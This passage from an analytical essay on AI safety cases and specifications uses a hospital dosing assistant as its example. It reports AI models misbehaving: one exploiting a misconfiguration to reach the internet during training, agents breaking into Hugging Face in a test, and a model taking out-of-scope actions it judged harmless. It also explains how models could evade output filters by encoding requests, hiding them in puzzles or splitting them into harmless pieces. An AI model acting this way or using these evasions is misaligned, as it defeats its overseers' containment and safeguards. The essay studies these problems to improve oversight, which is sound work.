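The proof and the claim about records together support the limit on overdoses, and neither is enough alone. The silent trial supports the limit of ten other mistakes a year, since it puts the upper bound at about seven. This margin is thin, and it disappears if answers about the same patient are correlated as in the earlier calculation. The hospital would then have to extend the trial or include more patients.

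The argument is weakest where it relies on the accuracy of the records. Suppose one recorded weight in 1,000 is wrong. Two answers a day will then depend on a wrong weight, or about 7,300 in ten years, and the hospital's promise allows only one of those to be an overdose. Most of the errors will be harmless, since a difference of a kilogram rarely matters, but recording 137 kilograms for a patient who weighs 62 could be fatal. To show by audit that no more than one wrong weight in 7,300 leads to an overdose, the hospital would have to find about 22,000 wrong weights, none of them dangerous, which would mean reweighing some 22 million patients.

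Neither a better language model nor a longer proof would strengthen this claim, but the hospital could fit scales to the beds, send each reading straight to the record, and have the program refuse any dose when the scale and the typed weight disagree. An overdose would then usually require two errors, though they wouldn't be fully independent. If a clerk links bed four's scale to the patient in bed three, and a nurse copies the weight from the same display, the two weights will agree and both be wrong.

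Stating the weakest link also helps the hospital spend its money wisely. Without the outline, its managers might well have paid for another 300,000 test answers, because those are easy to buy and produce an impressive number.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Much of the work on safety cases for the most capable AI models builds on *Safety Cases*, a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues. *Safety Cases* describes four categories of argument. *Inability* means that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe. *Control* means that safeguards would stop it from causing one even if it tried. *Trustworthiness* means that it would behave well although it could do otherwise, and *deference* means that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Clymer and his colleagues expect developers to need the later categories as models become more capable, because inability will stop being true.

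The safety case for the ward assistant can rely mostly on the first two, because the assistant can't order a drug and a separate program controls which doses appear. A general-purpose agent with internet access has many more ways to cause harm, so its developer soon has to argue about how the model is disposed to behave. Tests that the model can recognise as tests provide only weak evidence for such an argument.

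In early 2025 a group including Tomek Korbak sketched a control argument that partly avoids this weakness. Its main claim is that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company won't smuggle out sensitive data. A red team builds models that try to do so in a copy of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often the safeguards catch them. Because the red team supplies models that behave badly, the developer doesn't have to rely on how the real agent behaves under test. The argument still assumes that the red team is at least as good at stealing data as the real agent, and that the safeguards work as well in practice as in the copy.

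Later that year, Anthropic moved from sketches towards a real case by publishing a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's own work or other people's. It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument, which it could do because the argument was written down.

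OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. The company wants developers to prepare structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The same month, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access.

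The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers do the following:

- avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and check training data for such flaws by hand as well as with AI agents
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue
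- hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades it, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning
- attack their own containment systems with partly trained models to find gaps
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an account on a Chinese technology site, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, any of whom could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews.

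OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aviation safety case relies on engineers' understanding of why the parts behave as they do, but nobody understands a large language model that well. Safety cases for these models therefore have to rely more on testing, although testing is poorly suited to showing that rare failures are rare enough.

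The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, and don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A convincing case that a training run won't escape its containment would give the hospital no evidence about doses. OpenAI deals with later stages separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September measures would be enough but thought a full version of them would be "miles ahead" of present practice.

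### Confirmation bias and independent review

Leveson has long criticised safety cases because they require people to argue for a conclusion. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. This *confirmation bias* affects even honest people. The structure of a safety case can make it worse, because a tidy diagram of claims looks complete even if the people who drew it overlooked an important hazard.

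Her concern has a precedent. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

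Supporters of safety cases reply that independent review is the remedy for this bias. An outside reviewer has no stake in the conclusion and can formally record objections, called defeaters, that the authors must answer. The alternatives are also open to bias. A developer who publishes only test scores can choose flattering tests, and without a stated argument nobody can identify the step that fails.

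Recent experience partly supports the reply. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026 with tighter security. Later that month, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI's own staff had strong reasons to find those vulnerabilities first, so the outside groups evidently added something.

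But the Nimrod safety case had an independent reviewer too. The Ministry of Defence had appointed the company QinetiQ as an adviser, and the inquiry found that QinetiQ approved the work without examining it properly. Besides formal independence, a reviewer therefore needs time, access to the system and its incident records, the power to withhold approval, and a fee that doesn't depend on her conclusion.

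The review in OpenAI's September guidelines falls short of this, at least as IT之家 describes it. The managers with a veto work for the company, and some are responsible for the training they would have to stop. Performance reviews that cover safety give them a reason to take it seriously, but they presumably also have reasons to finish a model on time. According to the November post, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions, but neither is an outside body in the way a regulator is.

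Independent review is better at finding weak arguments than missing ones. A reviewer who reads the ward assistant's safety case will probably question the audits of patients' weights, because the case mentions them, but nothing in it will remind her of a hazard that its writers forgot. Leveson advises having analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The hospital could hire a pharmacist from elsewhere and give her a month on the wards to write the argument for switching the assistant off, before she reads the safety case.

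## What AI developers specify today, and what is left out

An outside pharmacist hired to argue against the ward assistant would soon ask what its language model is for. The company that trained the model has probably published hundreds of pages about it, but few of them would answer her question.

Large developers publish three main kinds of document. A *behaviour document* describes how the model should act. A *catastrophic-risk framework* covers the company's own decisions about which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when it finds them. A *usage policy* binds customers by contract. With each major model, developers also release a *system card* that reports test results and known faults.

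### Behaviour documents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. A few root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's other rules, then instructions from the company that built the product, then those from the user. At the bottom are default guidelines, such as avoiding swearing, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. So if the ward assistant's builder has limited it to adult patients, the model should decline a nurse's question about a child.

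A builder can use this to impose a scope, but OpenAI doesn't supply one. It gives builders broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict their users too tightly will be less competitive. An assistant that refuses too much might well lose users to competitors, but this is less likely to happen to one that answers too much, because nurses would find it helpful until an answer led to harm. Under the same version, the model should also agree a "scope of autonomy" with the user before working alone on a long task, including acceptable side effects and when to stop and ask. That resembles an operating envelope, but the user and the model draw it up for one task at a time.

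OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company still sets the limits, and builders and then users direct the model within them. The commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. One new rule forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work. Another requires it to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test. But OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

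Anthropic relies more on character and judgement. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for Claude to read, and treats it as the "final authority" on what it wants its Claude models to be. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document in training to generate examples and rank the model's answers. The constitution favours principles over rigid rules but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also has models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution, so the document is least complete for the products most likely to have a narrow scope.

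Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic promises to describe the gaps in places such as its system cards. No outside body has to confirm that a model follows either document. Publishing them still helps, because anyone can compare a model's behavior with what its developer wanted. In Khlaaf's terms, though, most of the content is system requirements, and few rules include a number that a test could check.

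### Catastrophic-risk frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks model abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

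GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

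Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and outside review of those reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request such a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models sets out a main argument, divides it into numbered claims and lists the limitations.

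The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines critical capability levels for several dangers, including large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. The company reviews a safety case before releasing any model that reaches one of these levels.

### Usage policies and system cards

Usage policies come closest to addressing the hospital directly. Anthropic's latest policy, in force from 12 November 2026, restricts weapons development, election interference and unauthorised surveillance, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). It permits use in health, law and finance only if a person has the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, as Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports. A nurse reading a dose from a screen might satisfy that condition on paper even if she lacks the time or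 knowledge to catch a mistake.

Developers enforce these policies by monitoring for banned activity and closing accounts. This works better against a customer who asks about nerve agents than against one who carelessly builds a dosing tool, because the tool's questions look ordinary.

System cards descend from model cards, which were proposed with a section for scope. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) recommended that developers publish a short document with each model, listing its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. That was easy for one of the paper's examples, a model that detected smiles in photographs. Today's system cards are much longer and report far more tests, but developers of general-purpose models have little to list as out of scope beyond uses that their policies already ban.

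### The documents against a full specification

The table compares all these documents with the parts of a specification that the hospital needed for its ward. It gives separate marks for catastrophic harms, such as an engineered epidemic, and ordinary ones, such as a wrong dose, because the documents treat them very differently.

| Part | Catastrophic harms | Ordinary harms | Basis for the marks |
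|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Partly covered | Partly covered | Usage policies ban some uses and put conditions on others, but don't limit customers to a list of permitted ones |
| People affected | Covered | Partly covered | OpenAI has red lines against violence, weapons and mass surveillance; the people a wrong answer could hurt depend on the product |
| Inputs | Partly covered | Absent | OpenAI gives web pages and tool results no authority to issue instructions by default, but sets no standard for how recent a patient's weight must be |
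| Tools and permissions | Partly covered | Partly covered | The rule against delegating forbidden work, quoted by thezvi; customers choose what the model can reach |
| Misuse | Covered | Partly covered | thezvi lists harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties among OpenAI's named risks; a tired nurse with the wrong record open is neither |
| Cumulative effects at scale | Partly covered | Absent | Google DeepMind tracks large-scale manipulation; OpenAI's framework leaves persuasion out |
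| Tolerable risk | Partly covered | Absent | Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely" |
| Fallback | Partly covered | Partly covered | OpenAI tells the model to "default to inaction" if root rules conflict; a pharmacist's phone number is up to the customer |
| Monitoring | Covered | Absent | Anthropic describes how it monitors use of its models inside the company, but not how a ward would notice drug errors |
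| Responsibilities | Partly covered | Partly covered | The trust's powers over outside review; the Hindustan Times account of human review in health uses |
| Re-approval | Partly covered | Absent | Anthropic sets the timing of Risk Reports; no rule makes customers repeat their tests when the model changes |

These marks involve judgement. "Covered" means that a developer has addressed the item, not that its measures work. A customer could fill some of the gaps, as the hospital did.

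### Ordinary uses and ordinary harms

The 2025 Model Spec gives the ward assistant's main hazard, "providing incorrect medication dosages", as an example of an execution error. It suggests reducing the impact of such errors by avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. The hospital's entry for the same hazard has a severity, a frequency, a maximum dose and a program that enforces that maximum. OpenAI could hardly have supplied those, because the harm from a wrong dose depends on whether the reader is a nurse about to give the drug, a student or a novelist.

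The risk frameworks wouldn't cover this hazard either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Suppose the ward assistant killed one patient a year in each of 2,000 hospitals. Those 2,000 deaths would be in the range that OpenAI calls severe, but drug errors are not novel, and each hospital would see only one accident a year.

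Persuasion is a more disputed omission. OpenAI dropped it from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and deals with it in what it calls its wider safety stack. The commentator thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the framework's first version had a Critical level for content able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list later that year. Mylius found no systematic method of hazard analysis in developers' frameworks, so outsiders can't easily tell which list is better.

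A company that tracks only three dangers can build demanding tests for each and assign its best people to them. But a reader may wrongly take good results on those three as evidence that the model is safe in general.

### Risk levels in words

OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for severity, but to state a tolerable risk, the company would also have to give the probability it is willing to accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that its safeguards sections don't generally state a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

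In its August report, Anthropic expresses probabilities in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 70 per cent, which makes the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail against it 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. Another might take them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, which gives 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3 per cent. Both readings are fair, but the second result is more than seven times the first.

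Anthropic has good reason to avoid precise estimates, since nobody has the data for them. Carlucci's team refused to rank their hazards for the same reason. But deciding how much risk to tolerate doesn't require such an estimate. The hospital's board set its limit at one dangerous dose in ten years before anyone knew how often the assistant would fail. A developer could likewise publish the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, and admit that it can't yet show the risk is below that figure.

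### Anthropic's change of policy

A developer can also revise a commitment when it becomes hard to keep. In 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. It repeated the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Whether the company holds back now depends partly on its competitors, and an appendix covers commitments related to them. The roadmap sets public goals, on which the company reports its progress, instead of firm conditions for stopping. When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It mainly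 argued that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace.

This argument may be right, but it could equally have been made in 2023. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the rewrite, made roughly this point, saying that if the pledge had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have included that condition, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. In October 2026, thezvi reported a similar charge in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model.

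Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company also finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards almost three months before the target date.

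Anthropic is willing to slow down without a rule that forces it to. But a binding rule would better protect people who rely on the limits, because Anthropic may decide differently next time. The August Risk Report lists two thresholds that Anthropic had changed since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have honest reasons to change a threshold, for instance because its tests have become too easy. But Anthropic needed no outside agreement to make these changes, whereas a medical device maker needs the regulator's agreement to go beyond its authorised plan. Amodei now wants a law that lets regulators block both the release and the training of a model.

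### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document each new model, give information to companies that build on it, follow copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them, including by adversarial methods, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

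A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks from models in the systemic class:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they define levels, decide which level is acceptable, and justify the choice to the EU's AI Office. This comes closer to stating a tolerable risk than the voluntary frameworks do, but the provider still chooses the level.

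The code also calls for a description of how the provider intends the model to behave, including its principles, how it ranks instructions and the topics it should refuse. European regulators thus expect something like a Model Spec, with a forbidden list of topics. The Act requires providers to document a model's intended tasks, but a provider can name tasks as broad as writing and analysis. A narrow answer could even take the model out of the general-purpose category, which the Act defines by the ability to do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside these rules regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

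These duties require providers to study a few grave dangers and pass information along, but they leave whoever builds the product to define the conditions it should operate in, so they don't amount to a design scope. Providers must also tell the AI Office about changes to their frameworks, which makes revisions harder to hide. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks.

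Legally backed commitments may also cover less than the voluntary policies did. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the European and Californian rules and keeps some practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent document is weaker than its main policy and that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

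### Should a general-purpose model have a scope?

Developers have serious reasons for leaving permitted uses open. The first is that nobody could list them all. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundation for society comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and nobody drew up a list of permitted uses for the internet. Companies did not foresee many of the valuable uses they made possible. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot to explain a consent form to a parent in Tigrinya, a use that no committee would have thought to approve.

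A list of permitted uses would also cause harm. A wrong answer about a drug may lead to an incident report, but nobody records what happens after a model refuses to answer someone who lives a day's travel from a doctor. Somebody would also have to decide what goes on the list. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against AI whose benefits or control are concentrated among a few, and a handful of companies approving every use would be one form of concentrated control.

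Developers also argue that judgement copes with new situations better than rules do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives this as a reason for the October revision. Anthropic's constitution adds that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than helping the people it talks to. There is some evidence that narrow training can have broader effects like this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

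But good judgement can't supply a fact missing from the record. Anthropic also accepts that rules are better where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters most, as is surely the case with drug doses. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it judged the action harmless. A firm rule enforced in software would have blocked those actions.

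The last argument is that gradual release teaches developers things they could never have learned by analysis. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI credits such experience with improving its safety measures. Limited access, monitoring and trained refusals can each catch some of what the others miss. OpenAI's model for long tasks failed during staff use in ways that its tests had not captured, and restricting access at that stage protected the public.

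Gradual release is much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 people, who each ask ten questions a day for 30 days. If none of the 3 million answers is dangerous, and someone would have noticed if one were, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one in a million on the rate of dangerous answers. If the developer then opens the model to 500 million people who use it at the same rate, they will receive 5 billion answers a day, and up to 5,000 of those could be dangerous. The failures a developer learns from can also harm others, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

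Khlaaf replies that aviation regulators certify particular designs rather than a generic vehicle, and that assessors can likewise evaluate a model one application at a time. The developer doesn't have to foresee every application, because the organisation that deploys the model can specify its own. The hospital, which knows far more about night shifts than any AI company does, wrote an envelope for the ward in a few lines.

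This answer is weak because the deployer depends on facts only the developer has. The hospital can't find out what data the model learned from, and may not hear about an update in time. Other industries have dealt with this problem by giving components their own documents. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, and an engine's maker has to state its operating limits and how to install it. Carmakers use parts that were designed without a specific car in mind. The designers write down what they assumed about the car, and the carmaker has to check that the assumptions hold.

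An AI developer could do the same without listing permitted uses. It could publish how often the model misreads a table or follows a user's instructions over the builder's, which languages and document lengths it tested, and how much notice it will give before changing the model. It would remain responsible for dangers the model poses in any setting, such as help with biological weapons, which the risk frameworks are right to assess without waiting for an application. The hospital would be responsible for the risks specific to using the model on its ward.

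This division works when there is a deployer. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the product, so on Khlaaf's reasoning it is the deployer and is responsible for the specification. It could plausibly write one for each high-stakes use, such as questions about medicines, and none for low-stakes uses such as poems and party invitations. Without those specifications, even a careful envelope for the hospital's ward assistant leaves a gap that the hospital can't close, because a nurse who gets no answer from the assistant can put the same question to a chatbot on her phone.

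## Whether any scope can hold for general or self-changing systems

The chatbot on the nurse's phone answers questions on almost any subject, and newer systems also write and run programs. Some researchers argue that no scope could hold for systems this general. Their arguments concern what any checking procedure can decide, filters, and machinery that maintains and changes itself. Researchers have proved parts of these arguments, but the rest depends on assumptions about how people will build and use AI.

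### Why no procedure can check every program

The *halting problem* is to tell whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly and in finite time for every program and input. Running the program and waiting doesn't always settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year might finish later.

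*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this result to almost everything people want to know about programs. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than how its text is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which constructs a program that first runs some other program and, if that one finishes, behaves like a program with the property. A procedure that could always decide whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

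Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same construction to harm. Their program runs any chosen program in isolation and then takes an action that harms people, so it causes harm only if the chosen program finishes. Their argument has five steps:

1. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. *Proved.*
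2. A procedure that could decide whether any program will harm people could also decide whether any program will finish. *Proved*, by the construction above.
3. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. *Proved.*
4. A superintelligent system, one far more intelligent than any human, would be able to run any program. *Assumed.*
5. So nobody can guarantee that such a system will be contained. *Argued.*

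Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a program that nobody can currently check. It searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but they have not proved it. An inspector would have to prove it to certify that the program will never open the safe. Pérez-Acle ran the program past two million and the safe stayed shut, but this does not prove that it would stay shut for larger numbers.

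The argument's weak step is concluding that nobody can contain a system because it can run any program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, points out that engineers need to check only the program they have written, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Rice's theorem likewise doesn't prevent engineers from proving the hospital's dose-checking program correct.

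CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person could in principle work through any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to work on for reasons. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as software for scheduling trains, but argue that this can't help contain a superintelligence. They think a system built to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. No theorem supports this claim about what a useful system would need.

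They also concede that people make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, which would leave a small but positive error rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war, but they doubted that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from the system's power and unfamiliarity, not from Turing's proof.

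### What it costs to run only checkable programs

Engineers can avoid the problem by running a program only if they can show that it is safe. Linux does this for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to its core. A verifier accepts only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. In a related method, *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with a proof of its safety that the recipient's computer can check.

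Pérez-Acle shows that, for a general programming language, any rulebook that never admits an unsafe program also fails to admit some safe program of about the same length as the rulebook. A longer rulebook can admit more safe programs but will still miss some.

He also measured how often a very crude rule rejects safe systems. The rule admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Among all the tiny systems with three possible states, it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones, and with five states it admitted 47.3 per cent. Exact checking was possible for systems this small, so the rule rejected safe ones because it was crude, not because of undecidability. Engineers can reduce that kind of error with better rules.

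They can also rewrite a requirement so that a finite record is enough to confirm it. Such a record can confirm that a program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never open the safe. On the ward, the hospital might replace "never show a dose based on the wrong weight" with "show the weight used, and wait for the nurse to confirm it, before showing a dose". Software can confirm that the new rule was followed, but the rule protects the patient only if the nurse actually looks at the weight.

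*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes assembling AI systems from a finite set of operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to reach an end state in a finite number of steps. This would avoid the halting problem by design. But developers train language models rather than assembling them from proven operations, and nobody knows how to prove much about the result, so at present this method would mean giving up the abilities that make the models attractive.

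### Agents that run programs

A language model does a limited amount of computing for each piece of text it produces, so the halting problem doesn't arise at that step. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) attribute the difficulty of verifying agent safety to the *harness*, the software that runs the programs a model writes and returns the results to it. They prove that no procedure can predict, for every agent built this way, whether it will run a dangerous program.

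Their result also exposes a gap in some lists of permitted tools. An *interpreter* is a tool that runs whatever program it receives. If the list includes one, the agent can give it a dangerous program as data without using any tool that is off the list, so the list limits the agent very little. The ward assistant has no interpreter, and the hospital should write down that nobody may add one later for convenience.

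Real computers have limited time and memory, and under such limits the question becomes decidable. But Franco and Gershenson show that it can be *PSPACE-complete*, and nobody knows a method for solving such problems that stays fast as they grow. A verifier that can only watch what an agent does may have to observe every situation the agent could be in. An agent that remembers ten items, each with 100 possible values, has about 10²⁰ possible situations. Checking a billion of them a second would take more than 3,000 years.

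These are worst cases. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all the violations he could identify. But he also wrote a program to defeat each checker, which computed the checker's verdict on it and then did the opposite. Every checker that stopped before the end of the allotted time was wrong about the program written against it.

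Undecidability therefore matters more in practice when someone or something is looking for cases the checker misses. An engineer writing a dose calculator isn't looking for them, but an attacker is, and a capable agent that training has rewarded for getting past obstacles might be too.

### Systems that approve their own changes

Suppose an AI may rewrite parts of itself if a gate, a program that evaluates each proposed version, approves the change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no gate can judge every proposal correctly. The proof constructs a proposed version that runs the gate on itself. This version is an improvement if the gate rejects it and harms performance if the gate accepts it. The paper compares this with evaluator hacking, in which a system exploits the test meant to judge it. It also shows that even an easier task, finding a single real improvement, can be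 impossible if the part of the system that proposes changes behaves in this way.

The gate can avoid wrong approvals by accepting only changes that come with a checkable proof of safety, but it would then reject many good changes. It would reject nearly all good changes to today's models, in effect freezing them, because training alters billions of numbers at once and nobody can prove how the resulting model will behave.

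The hospital has already chosen something close to this by fixing the model's version and testing any replacement. A bad version can still pass the tests, but people have time to look at the results and the version under test has no part in deciding whether it passes, two protections that a system changing itself every hour would lack.

### Filters that see only part of the harm

Developers often rely on filters to screen a model's inputs or outputs. David Glukhov and colleagues concluded in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a filter can't reliably block text by its meaning. They assume the model follows instructions well, including instructions about the form of its answer, so a user could ask for the answer in a code that the user can read but the filter can't. If the output is a program, the problem is again undecidable, because the filter would have to work out what the program does.

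Their second problem would arise even if the filter interpreted every message correctly. A user can ask for harmless pieces of information and combine them. On the ward, a filter might block every question about a child's dose, but a nurse could ask for the maximum dose of a drug for a 60-kilogram adult, divide it by 60, and multiply the result by the child's weight of 18 kilograms. The filter would have correctly allowed a question about an adult, and the nurse would have a figure for a child that may well be wrong, since children often process drugs differently.

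In 2025 a team including Sarah Ball and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser studied filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. The team used *time-lock puzzles*, which take a known amount of computing to solve and have no shortcut. If someone hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve it and respond, but the weaker filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The team proved that for some models, no efficient prompt filter works, and found a setting in which filtering outputs is also infeasible. These proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

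The two papers together support this argument:

1. A filter reads text from outside the model, often one message at a time, with less computing power than the model has. *Assumed*, though it describes many products.
2. People can assemble some harmful results from harmless messages. *Shown* by example.
3. People can hide some harmful requests so that the model can recover them and the filter can't. *Proved* for certain models, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.
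4. So a filter of this kind can't block every harmful use without also blocking harmless ones. *Follows* for those models.
5. So developers can't make a general-purpose model safe with outside filters alone. *Argued.*

A developer can weaken the assumptions. A filter could read whole conversations, but a user can split a task between two accounts or two companies' products. The filter could have as much computing power as the model, at roughly twice the cost. Or it could reject anything it doesn't understand, including puzzles, codes and unfamiliar languages. This last measure suits a narrow product such as the ward assistant, which has no reason to accept puzzles. It doesn't suit a chatbot for programmers, which has to accept code that its filter can't fully analyse.

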